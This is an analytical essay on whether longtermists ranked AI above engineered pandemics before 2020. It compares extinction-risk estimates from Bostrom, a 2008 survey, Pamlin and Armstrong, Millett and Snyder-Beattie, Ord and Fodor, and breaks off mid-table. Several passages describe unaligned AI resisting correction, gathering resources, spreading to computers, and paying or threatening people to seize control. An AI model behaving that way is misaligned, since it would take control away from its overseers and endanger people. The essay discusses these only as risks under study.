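# Did AI already outrank engineered pandemics in longtermist priorities before 2020?

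## The claim that AI overtook biosecurity, and how to test it

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Most early members cared about global poverty and health. Those who became longtermists turned to dangers that could end or cripple civilisation, and their writing repeatedly discusses two of these, engineered pandemics and AI systems that people might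 fail to control.

AI and biosecurity compete for the same donors and many of the same recruits. On one account, biosecurity was the higher priority, or at least an equal one, until about 2020, and AI overtook it afterwards. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what counts as a higher priority.

### Terms and organisations

Longtermists care so much about extinction because of how many people may live in the future. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd supposes one generation per century for the next 100 million years, or a million future generations. He compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but far worse if we also count future generations, because nobody would be left to have descendants.

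An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. COVID-19 most likely killed over 20 million people, by Todd's figure, and was nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

An engineered pandemic starts from a pathogen that people have deliberately modified or created, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. Todd imagines an attacker releasing ten diseases at once, each as contagious as measles, as deadly as Ebola and causing no symptoms for the first three months. Nearly everyone in the world would be infected before the first patients felt ill. Specialists call the risk of a biological disaster large enough to threaten civilisation a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR).

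Biosecurity means work to prevent or limit biological disasters, and as a funding category it covers natural as well as engineered pandemics. People can support such work without being longtermists. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. A biosecurity grant is therefore weaker evidence of concern about extinction than it may seem.

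Unaligned AI is a very capable AI system whose goals conflict with human interests and which people cannot correct. Todd argues that developers train a system by rewarding it for achieving long-term goals, and that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and gathers resources. Such a system may resist correction without malice, even if its developers meant its goal to be harmless. "AI risk" now covers more than this scenario. In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the top-ranked AI risks include dictators using AI to concentrate power, which can happen with a perfectly obedient system.

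Most of the evidence comes from four organisations. 80,000 Hours, which Todd and MacAskill co-founded, is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers and publishes a list of the world's most pressing problems. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of longtermist work in this period, drawing mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The Future of Humanity Institute was an Oxford University research institute, open from 2005 to 2024, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues developed much of the theory of existential risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main conferences and online forum and supports local groups.

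### The claim in three premises

Stated in full, the overtaking claim has three parts:

1. Before 2020, longtermists placed biosecurity level with AI or ahead of it.
2. After 2020, they placed AI ahead of biosecurity.
3. Both statements refer to the same measure.

All three have to hold. If AI was already ahead before 2020, it did not overtake biosecurity afterward, however large its lead became. And if the early evidence concerns, say, one funder's grants while the late evidence concerns what people think is most dangerous, together they do not show that the ranking changed.

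AI's current lead is easy to document, at least in what organisations say. 80,000 Hours now puts the risks of advanced AI at the top of its list. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a growing sense among the most prominent organisations that "making AGI go well is functionally all that matters". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn the full range of tasks people can. But an essay about AI crowding out everything else isn't evidence that biosecurity once ranked above AI.

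*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), an article in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street Magazine, comes closest to making the whole claim. It reports that longtermists recognised biosecurity as a significant existential risk as early as 2014, and that today they regard AI as "the most severe x–risk of all". The article doesn't say that AI overtook biosecurity, though readers will probably infer it. Longtermists could have considered biosecurity significant in 2014 while already ranking AI higher, and the "tectonic shift" in the article is mainly a shift away from global poverty.

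Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* tells a similar story but places the shift earlier, in 2016, and describes it as a move from global poverty to AI. According to the article, that was the year Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area and 80,000 Hours declared AI the world's most pressing problem. If this account is even roughly right, it counts against the claim that AI overtook biosecurity, because AI would have risen well before 2020 and at the expense of global poverty.

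A narrower version of the claim is about where people work. In *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a forum post urging more work on biological threats, the author suspects that "too many people working on GCR have moved into working on AI" (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). This would be true even if biosecurity had always been the smaller field and had lost some of its people.

None of these authors asserts all three premises together, so the overtaking claim is best treated as an unattributed assumption. Todd says 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014 and concluded in 2016 that AI was the most likely source of the next great transition in history. A reader could easily mistake this order of publication for an order of priority, but Todd adds that he and his colleagues had been tracking AI long before 2016.

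### Four measures

"Outrank" can refer to at least four things, and people slide between them without noticing.

*Estimated risk* is the probability someone assigns to a catastrophe from a given source over a stated period. A *problem ranking* orders problems by how much good one more person or dollar would do, so it depends on how dangerous a problem is, how solvable it is, and how many people already work on it. The *preferred share* is the percentage of resources that a survey respondent thinks a problem should receive. *Actual allocation* is the money and people the problem received.

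Suppose a donor called Maria, who runs a small foundation. All her numbers are invented.

| Measure | AI | Biosecurity | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk: chance of an existential catastrophe this century | 10% | 2% | AI |
| Problem ranking: risk removed by the next $10 million | 0.01 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points | Biosecurity |
| Preferred share of a longtermist budget | 60% | 40% | AI |
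| Actual allocation: her foundation's grants last year | $3 million | $7 million | Biosecurity |

Maria puts the risk from AI at 10%, five times the 2% she gives for pandemics. But she thinks the next $10 million would remove only a thousandth of the AI risk, or 0.01 percentage points, because the good researchers already have funding. The same money would remove a hundredth of the pandemic risk, or 0.02 percentage points, because useful equipment remains undeveloped for lack of money. She therefore favours biosecurity for the next dollar, but favours AI when dividing a whole budget, because she expects the cheap opportunities in biosecurity to run out quickly. Her grants went mostly to biosecurity because more biosecurity groups applied. These positions are consistent, but someone who saw only her grants would wrongly conclude that she considers pandemics the greater danger.

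Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, written while she worked at Open Philanthropy, put the existential risk from AI at roughly 20–30% and the risk from biology at roughly 1–3%, which makes AI about seven to thirty times as dangerous. She also thought that a number of generalists, meaning people good at operations, research or writing, should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity, which she considered much more neglected and had more straightforward work to do. Her advice was about generalists at that time, and she did not extend it to technical AI researchers. Someone could cite her post for either side by quoting only the percentages or only the career advice.

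Cotra's figures also depend on where she draws the line between the two risks. In a reply to a commenter, she guessed that the biological figure, which she took largely from a colleague, includes people using AI to design worse pathogens but leaves out a misaligned AI that uses a bioweapon to seize power. Biological defences would help in that case too, so she accepted that the comparison somewhat favours AI. Any pair of risk estimates involves deciding how to count such overlapping cases, and many forecasters never say how they did it.

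The regular survey of effective altruists lets respondents rate many causes, so the size of AI's lead depends on which answers one counts. One report in the series, *EA Survey*, found that half of respondents considered biosecurity a near-top priority, but far fewer chose it as the top priority than chose AI or global poverty. Biosecurity therefore looks like a major cause only if one counts high ratings as well as first places. The ratings are also only a rough measure of the share of resources respondents want each cause to receive. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 1,850 people answered on a five-step scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". Such answers show which causes people want to favour, but converting them into budget percentages requires guesswork.

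### Reversal and widening gap

In a reversal, AI starts behind biosecurity on a given measure and later moves ahead on that same measure, whereas in a widening gap, AI is already ahead and extends its lead. The later record shows AI well ahead in both cases, so only the starting positions distinguish them.

Evidence of a reversal should come from the same group at both dates. Open Philanthropy, for example, put biosecurity first among its catastrophic-risk priorities in 2015. A recent survey in which members favour AI does not show that this order reversed, because it covers the opinions of a different and much larger group of people rather than a funder's working priorities. Showing a reversal at Open Philanthropy requires a later ranking or later grants from Open Philanthropy. If the two causes were level and AI then moved ahead, AI could loosely be said to have overtaken biosecurity, but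 this would not strictly be a reversal because neither cause had been behind.

The gap between AI and biosecurity can widen in percentage points while narrowing as a ratio. Suppose AI receives 30% of a budget and biosecurity 10%, and five years later the shares are 50% and 25%. AI's lead has grown from 20 percentage points to 25, but AI now receives twice as much as biosecurity, down from three times as much. A claim about the gap is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure, and the answer should include both measures when they disagree.

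Biosecurity funding can also grow while its share of the total falls. Suppose a fund gives $60 million to AI and $40 million to biosecurity, and later gives $300 million and $100 million. Biosecurity now gets two and a half times as much money, and people in the field would rightly say that it is booming, but its share has fallen from 40% to 25%. For the same reason, a large total doesn't by itself show whether biosecurity's share rose, fell or stayed the same. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, for example, had already paid out hundreds of millions of dollars when 80,000 Hours interviewed its head, Andrew Snyder-Beattie.

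### Where "before 2020" ends

The 2020 cutoff is awkward because COVID-19 spread around the world in the first months of that year and may have changed what people thought about pandemics. Publication dates are a poor guide to whether an opinion was formed before then. The best-known case is Ord's *The Precipice*, which came out in March 2020 and puts the risk over the next century at one in ten for unaligned AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Ord has since explained that the text had to be final long before the book came out, so it describes the risks as he saw them about a year before publication.

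The rule is therefore to date an opinion by when its author formed it. Work published in March 2020 but written earlier counts as evidence of opinion before 2020, and the report states the delay wherever it cites such work. Survey answers likewise count for the year people gave them, even if the analysis appeared later. Recollections are harder to date. Todd's history of 80,000 Hours covers the years before 2020, but he wrote it long afterwards, knowing how things had turned out, so a ranking or grant record from the time carries more weight than his memory.

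## Estimates of extinction risk from 2002 to 2019

Before 2020, very few authors estimated the risks from AI and engineered pandemics side by side. Nick Bostrom ranked the two risks in 2002, participants at a conference gave numerical estimates for both in 2008, and a foundation published more figures in 2015. A 2017 paper modelled only the biological risk, and a later compiler listed its results alongside guesses about AI. These are all estimates of risk, not rankings of which problems to prioritise.

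### Bostrom's ordering of 2002

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) ranked badly programmed superintelligence, an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, fourth in a list of eleven "bangs", and a genetically engineered biological agent fifth. Bangs are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, and Bostrom considered them the most obvious of his four groups of existential risks. He listed them roughly from most to least likely. The top three were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Naturally occurring disease was ninth.

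AI's one-place lead in the list of bangs is weak evidence, because Bostrom attached no probabilities to the individual entries and offered the ordering "more to provide a basis for further discussion" than as a firm claim. But he also included AI in a second group, the "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a tiny part of what would have been desirable. One shriek is a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. He thought the shrieks had substantial probability, and he included no biological danger among them. Since existential risk covers both groups, AI was further ahead in his overall view than the list of bangs suggests.

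He put the total risk of existential disaster at no less than 25%, and called this a subjective opinion.

### The 2008 conference survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, describe an informal questionnaire that went round the participants, who were mainly academics. It asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. These are some of the median answers (half the respondents gave a higher figure and half a lower one):

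| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

Experts surveyed in 2008 gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction and engineered pandemics a 2% chance, but they ranked pandemics higher for smaller disasters. They thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, and three times as likely to kill a million. The survey can therefore support either ranking, depending on the size of the disaster.

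The ranking flips because the AI figure is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, while the figure for engineered pandemics falls from 10% to 2%. Respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone, but that only about one in five engineered pandemics of that size would leave no survivors. This is a rough reading, because the median respondent may differ from one column to the next.

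Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, makes the general point that the probability of a global catastrophe depends on how severe it has to be to count. This matters for the survey because it had no column for a permanent collapse of civilisation, which is also an existential catastrophe. AI ranks above engineered pandemics in the third column but not in the second, so the answers don't show which would rank higher for permanent collapse.

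The wording also slightly favoured AI in the comparison. Respondents estimated the total killed by AI, but only the number killed in the single biggest engineered pandemic, which leaves out the combined toll of several smaller pandemics. This probably makes less difference to the estimates for extinction than to those for a million deaths.

AI and nanotechnology weapons tied for the highest estimate of extinction risk, at 5% each. The estimate for all wars together was 4%, and the median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

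Participants gave AI the higher chance of causing extinction, but they seem to have had a clearer idea of what to do about biology. Sandberg and Bostrom report much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and some respondents suggested a global body to study and act on catastrophic risk. Some wanted governments to avoid funding AI and other emerging technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure these technologies ended up in the right hands. In EarthSky's interview *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom placed biological weapons and pandemic disease high among near- to mid-term catastrophes, and spoke separately of risks from powerful technologies that people might develop later. Someone who read only that interview could easily conclude that he ranked biology first.

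Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the survey's results with caution. They plot the individual answers but don't state the number of respondents, which must have been small because they all came from a single conference. The respondents were also self-selected, having chosen to spend several days discussing global catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some people may have left a box blank because they thought the risk was zero. If that happened more often for AI than for pandemics, the published medians exaggerate AI's lead. Gregory Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, knew of no other survey in which experts had estimated biological risks of this severity. He still advised readers to give it little weight, and noted that the individual answers varied considerably.

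### Pamlin and Armstrong's figures of 2015

The next side-by-side figures came from the Global Challenges Foundation report *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), which collected existing estimates for the next 100 years and gave most risks two numbers. An "infinite impact", which is close to an existential catastrophe, means that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The lower "infinite threshold" is a disaster large enough to set off a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact.

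| Risk over 100 years | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |

Pamlin and Armstrong's entry for synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, is the one to compare with AI because it covers engineered pathogens released deliberately or by accident.

Many readers will have seen a different figure in Aird's (2020) broad database of existential risk estimates, which lists Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for synthetic biology as 0.0001%. The original report gives 0.01% for synthetic biology and 0.0001% for a global pandemic. Aird noted that he had not properly read the report, and he took its definition of infinite impact from another review. Readers who rely on the database will think the gap between AI and synthetic biology was a hundred times wider than in Pamlin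 and Armstrong's report.

Even with the right figure, a range of 0–10% for AI doesn't strictly rank it above or below any risk smaller than 10%. The midpoint, 5%, is 500 times the figure for synthetic biology, but the range begins at zero. It also includes synthetic biology's 1% at the infinite threshold. Pamlin and Armstrong explain that AI is close to all or nothing, because most experts expect that an AI able to cross the threshold could also cause an infinite impact. They call AI the risk "where least is known", and say the only estimates came from a small group, many of whom had a passion for AI.

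Their text also contains the best support in any of these works for the view that biology came first: "Many experts see synthetic biology as the most serious future risk." They don't name the experts or say whether those experts had considered AI, and their own numbers for infinite impact suggest that AI is the greater risk. But the sentence shows that putting biology first was a recognisable position in 2015.

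The 0–10% range summarized other people's guesses, and Armstrong's own estimate may have been much higher. Aird lists a 2014 interview in which Armstrong put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at between a third and a half, and added that the number "fluctuates a lot". Armstrong gave the figure of one half for an AI that was "actually superintelligent", so his estimates may assume that someone builds one.

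### Three ways to estimate biological extinction risk

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimated the probability of extinction from disease in three ways, in order to assess whether preventing it was a good use of biosecurity money. The paper did not estimate the risk from AI.

Their first model reuses the 2008 survey's estimates of 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. They liked the survey because it directly measures the quantity they wanted. But they warned that the answers were probably subjective and unreliable, since nobody had checked how well the respondents judged probabilities or corrected for who chose to reply.

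The second model starts from laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic:

1. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had put the yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%.
2. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure, to between 0.004% and 0.2%.
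3. They assumed that the United States does a quarter of this research and multiplied by four, which gives a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% for the whole world.
4. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe. The yearly risk is then between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷.
5. Over 100 years this comes to between 0.00016% and 0.008%.

For the third model, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Earlier researchers had found that deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Under this law, the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is *x* raised to the power −*a*, where *a* comes from the historical record.

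For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, *a* is about 0.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. The chance that any one attack kills more than 5 billion people is therefore (5 × 10⁹)^−0.5, or about 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that a disaster of this size eventually leads to extinction. That gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or 0.014% per century.

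For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and a record of 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. About one war in 10,000 would then kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, a one in ten chance that biological weapons cause the deaths, and a one in ten chance that extinction follows. Multiplying these gives an extinction risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 0.005% per century.

Aird's database also misstates the upper end of the laboratory estimate, giving it as 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year when the paper gives that figure per century. This error overstates the biological risk by a factor of 100, whereas the synthetic biology error understated it by the same factor.

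### Why the models give such low numbers

The survey figure for engineered pandemics is more than a hundred times the largest result from the other two models, partly because Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted conservative estimates. They were arguing that reducing extinction risk is worth funding even if the risk is very small, so low inputs made their case harder to dismiss.

The more important reason is that the methods can take different things into account. A model based on past events assumes that attacks and wars will continue at the same rate and with the same pattern of deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say this misses what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets far more people build advanced biological weapons. A conference participant who guessed 2% could take that prospect into account, and presumably did.

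No pandemic or war has come close to killing everyone, so the models also have to extrapolate from recorded events to one far larger than any of them. Lewis calls this extrapolation extremely large and points out that the very worst disasters may follow a different pattern. The true risk could be lower than the models' estimates, because a disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance to kill everyone. It could also be much higher if future weapons have little in common with past ones.

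The models also rely on guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the one in 10,000 figure in their laboratory model as "somewhat arbitrary". If they had chosen one in 100, the result would have been 0.016% to 0.8% per century, with the upper end within a factor of three of the survey's estimate.

Nobody could have built a comparable model for AI at the time, because there was no record of AI disasters to extrapolate from. All estimates of AI risk were therefore judgements about a future technology. When one of them is compared with a historical model's estimate of biological risk, the difference could come from the methods as well as the dangers. The table below uses the survey's 5% for AI throughout and changes only the source of the biological figure.

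| Source of the biological estimate | Biological risk per century | AI at 5% is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemic (to 2100) | 2% | 2.5 |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% | about 360 |
| Power law, war | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| Laboratory research, upper end | 0.008% | 625 |
| Laboratory research, lower end | 0.00016% | about 31,000 |

Only the top row gives directly comparable estimates, since the same people answered both questions at the same time. Anyone who claims that experts before 2020 thought AI hundreds of times more dangerous than engineered pandemics has probably combined estimates made by different methods. Pamlin and Armstrong give figures with a similar weakness. They describe the existing estimates for synthetic biology as calculations about possible use in war, while the AI range came from enthusiasts' guesses.

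### How much the agreement is worth

AI ranks above engineered pandemics in Bostrom's ordering, in the survey's extinction column and, at least at the midpoint, in Pamlin and Armstrong's table. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it would be from three independent sources. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are "unlikely to be very independent", because many estimators had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length.

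These estimates are largely one group's opinion, repeated or adjusted by later authors, rather than separate findings. Bostrom wrote the 2002 paper, organised the 2008 conference and co-wrote the survey report. Pamlin and Armstrong cite that survey for both AI and synthetic biology, and their only other source for AI is a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel and its comments. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, as did Sandberg, Snyder-Beattie and Toby Ord, whom he and Pamlin thank for their help. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then used the survey as their first model.

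Reviewers of the field have also been unimpressed by the methods. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded that none of the existing estimates of human extinction used a rigorous, suitable method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019) were milder in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, finding no single best way to quantify such risks. They counted 67 quantified claims in their review, but comparisons between AI and engineered pandemics remained scarce.

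Aird lists a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, who build AI systems rather than study catastrophes. Their median answer gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction, the same as the 2008 figure. Aird lists no comparable answer from them about pandemics, so this result doesn't show which risk they considered greater. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a higher figure in 2019, estimating that failure to align AI with human aims reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, but he said he had made the number up.

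The agreement among these works therefore adds little to the 2008 survey as evidence of how dangerous AI and engineered pandemics are, because the works could all share the same mistake about AI.

The agreement is better evidence of what people believed. The claim that AI overtook biosecurity after 2020 is about longtermists' opinions, and people who persuaded one another still held those opinions. Given their role in the field, the views of Bostrom and his colleagues are a reasonable guide to early longtermist thinking, though not to what every longtermist thought. Among the general estimates of extinction or existential risk in Aird's database, none from before 2020 gives engineered pandemics a higher figure than AI, unless one uses the bottom of Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI. On this measure, AI was already ahead by 2008, and probably by 2002.

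AI's lead was modest and held only for the very worst outcomes. Someone in 2008 who cared most about disasters that kill a billion people could have accepted every median in the survey and still ranked engineered pandemics first.

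## The Precipice's estimates of one in ten and one in thirty

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* contains the best-known comparison of the two risks. One table gives Ord's best guess at the chance that each of eleven dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He explained most of the figures in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Aird commented on the rest in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020).

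| Danger | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
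| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of the total. Engineered pandemics come second, level with dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

The figures allow for the efforts Ord expects people to make to reduce these risks. He told his interviewers that the total risk would be about one in three if humanity kept mostly ignoring them. He expected near misses with AI and engineered pathogens to alert people to the dangers. Each entry in the table is his guess at the risk that remains after people respond, so a danger that provokes a strong response may be greater than its entry suggests.

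In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord recalls that his text was already locked when the COVID-19 pandemic began in late 2019. The table is therefore good evidence of what he thought in 2019. He recorded the interview slightly later, in a week when the new coronavirus was all over the news, and defended the same figures, so the first weeks of the outbreak had not changed his mind.

### How Ord reached one in ten for AI

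Ord's AI figure is the product of two probabilities:

1. There is about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century.
2. If they do, there is about a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future.

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 gives 0.1, or one in ten.

The first number has some outside support. Ord studied computer science as an undergraduate and has long followed AI, but he also points out that surveys of AI experts and of the public both give about 50%. He thinks anyone with a wildly different number has to explain why.

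The second number depends much more on judgement. Ord argues that humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future because they are intelligent and can communicate and work together. A more intelligent system would take away that advantage. It would not need robots, since it could spread to millions of unsecured computers and pay, threaten or entice people to act for it. The researchers trying to align such systems find the problem extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, so Ord doesn't see how anyone could put the chance of success much above 80%.

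Ord's one in ten for AI includes outcomes in which people survive. An AI that seized control might keep people alive because they interested it, and Ord would still call that an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost the future it could have had. His estimate therefore isn't directly comparable to the 5% in the 2008 survey, which was for extinction. Nor does his table show how AI and engineered pandemics compare on extinction alone.

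### How he reached one in thirty for engineered pandemics

Ord gave interviewers reasons for his estimate for engineered pandemics but did not calculate it by multiplying probabilities. He starts from natural risk. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower. Ord says the record supports a figure below about 1 in 2,000 per century, and he settles on about 1 in 10,000. The argument fits natural pandemics imperfectly because society has changed so much, but he thinks some changes raise the risk while others, such as antibiotics, quarantine and a theory of how disease spreads, lower it.

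Going from 1 in 10,000 to one in thirty multiplies the risk by more than 300, and Ord puts this down to intent. A natural pathogen evolves to spread, and it kills its hosts only so far as that helps. A person designing a pathogen may want it to kill as many people as possible. He describes three sources of engineered pandemics:

- Scientists do "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen deadlier or more infectious in order to study it. Ord thinks little of the existential risk comes from this, because an escaped pathogen would still resemble its wild relatives.
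- States develop biological weapons, with much larger resources and a deliberate aim of making diseases worse.
- Terrorists or cults may want to kill everyone. They are the weakest of the three today, but Ord guesses that over the century they account for more of the risk than states do.

The last guess depends on how quickly biological techniques spread. Ord says that with CRISPR, a method of editing genes, students could do what leading scientists had first done about a year earlier. As thousands or millions more people gain such abilities, it becomes more likely that one of them wants a worldwide catastrophe.

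Intent also helps explain why AI ranks higher still. One of the interviewers suggested that a catastrophe has to arise, spread across the world and then reach the last survivors. A disease has trouble with the last step, because some people live in remote places or serve on submarines. An AI trying to take control could go after them. Ord agreed that this made the later steps easier to picture, at least at a very high level.

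Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind the one-in-thirty estimate. Ord said he had held back "quite a lot" of what he thought about the worst possibilities because describing them might help someone carry them out. He admitted that this puts readers in a bad position, and that they shouldn't simply trust people who say they have heard frightening things. The blog post *Exaggerating the risks part 13: Ord on biorisk* argues that his book gives too little support for such a high number. If that is right, AI's lead was larger than the table shows, unless the AI figure is inflated by at least as much.

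### Does a factor of three amount to a ranking?

Ord warns in his caption that the figures show the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". His figure for AI is three times his figure for engineered pandemics, so an error of that size in one of them could make the two risks equal, either at one in thirty if the AI figure is too high or at one in ten if the pandemic figure is too low. If both errors occurred, engineered pandemics would be three times as dangerous as AI.

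Ord said in the interview, when discussing people who put the AI risk lower, that his 10% was "not all that different, really, from 2%", and that it wouldn't take much evidence to move someone from one to the other. At 2%, AI would rank below engineered pandemics. He also said that a little new evidence could most change the estimates for large, uncertain risks. AI and engineered pandemics are both risks of this kind.

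On the other side, Ord chose one in thirty when he could have written one in ten. Most of the smaller entries in the table are plain powers of ten, while one in thirty is about halfway between one in ten and one in a hundred on a logarithmic scale, so he evidently wanted to place engineered pandemics below AI. Some of his possible mistakes would also leave the order unchanged. For example, if he was too pessimistic about how well governments respond to danger, both figures are probably too high.

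A rough calculation shows how uncertain the ranking is. It treats each estimate as the centre of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with independent errors. If each figure has about a one in three chance of being wrong by more than a factor of three, the probability that AI is the greater risk is about 76%. If that chance is only one in ten, the probability is about 88%. So the table leaves doubt about which risk is greater, even for a reader who accepts Ord's account of his own uncertainty.

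There is much less doubt about what Ord believed. Even if he was unsure of the order, his best guess before COVID-19 was that AI was the greater risk. This counts against the idea that longtermists moved AI ahead only after 2020, although it is one author's view, and he worked at the institute that ran the 2008 survey.

Aird thought that uncertainty of only a factor of three was surprisingly confident for this subject, and that uncertainty about orders of magnitude might remain reasonable after years of research. He was also unsure what Ord's AI figure includes. It could cover only systems that ignore their operators' wishes and seize power, the scenario Ord mostly discusses. It could also cover systems that make catastrophic mistakes while trying to obey, systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner, or systems that carry out values humanity would reject on reflection. If Ord meant only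 the first kind, the full risk from AI would be higher than one in ten and its lead over engineered pandemics wider. Aird also noted that the table mainly shows the scale of each problem and leaves out how easy it is to make progress, so its implications for careers and donations are not obvious.

A commenter on Aird's post, Tobias, argued that Ord's figures were too high, partly because smaller engineered pandemics should have come first. One reply was that small engineered pandemics should appear only once effective genetic engineering is widespread, so their absence proves little. Another reply made the familiar argument that an AI catastrophe would be close to all or nothing. Aird was not convinced that this was true of AI in general, but he thought a pathogen was much less likely to kill everyone directly than to kill a very large number of people, perhaps enough to cause an existential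 catastrophe indirectly.

### Fodor's critique and the replies

In 2020 James Fodor published a critique of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that Ord had greatly overestimated both risks. He split each one into steps and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. For engineered pandemics there are five:

| Step towards extinction | Fodor's probability |
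|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
| Making it becomes feasible within a century | 10% |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in all major countries | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |
| All five | 0.0002% |

Fodor's argument depends mostly on the first step. The deadliest disease he knew of that spreads readily between people is a strain of Ebola that kills about 90% of those it infects. He took 7,000 people as the smallest population that could recover, so a pathogen would have to lead to the deaths of more than 99.9999% of humanity. It would also have to spread quickly in every climate, go undetected long enough to escape quarantine, and affect people of all ages and genetic backgrounds. Improving one of these properties may well weaken another. Ord had cited an experiment in which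 a researcher made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, but Fodor pointed out that none of the ferrets infected in this way died.

He also doubted that anyone would see such a project through. A new pathogen would need tests on many people, which would be hard to hide. A state could not easily use it as a deterrent, because proving that it had the weapon might reveal enough for other countries to prepare a defence. As biology gets cheaper, more people will be able to do harm, but more will also be able to develop treatments.

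For AI Fodor used four steps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with his own numbers for the same steps:

| Step towards existential catastrophe | Fodor | Shah |
|---|---|---|
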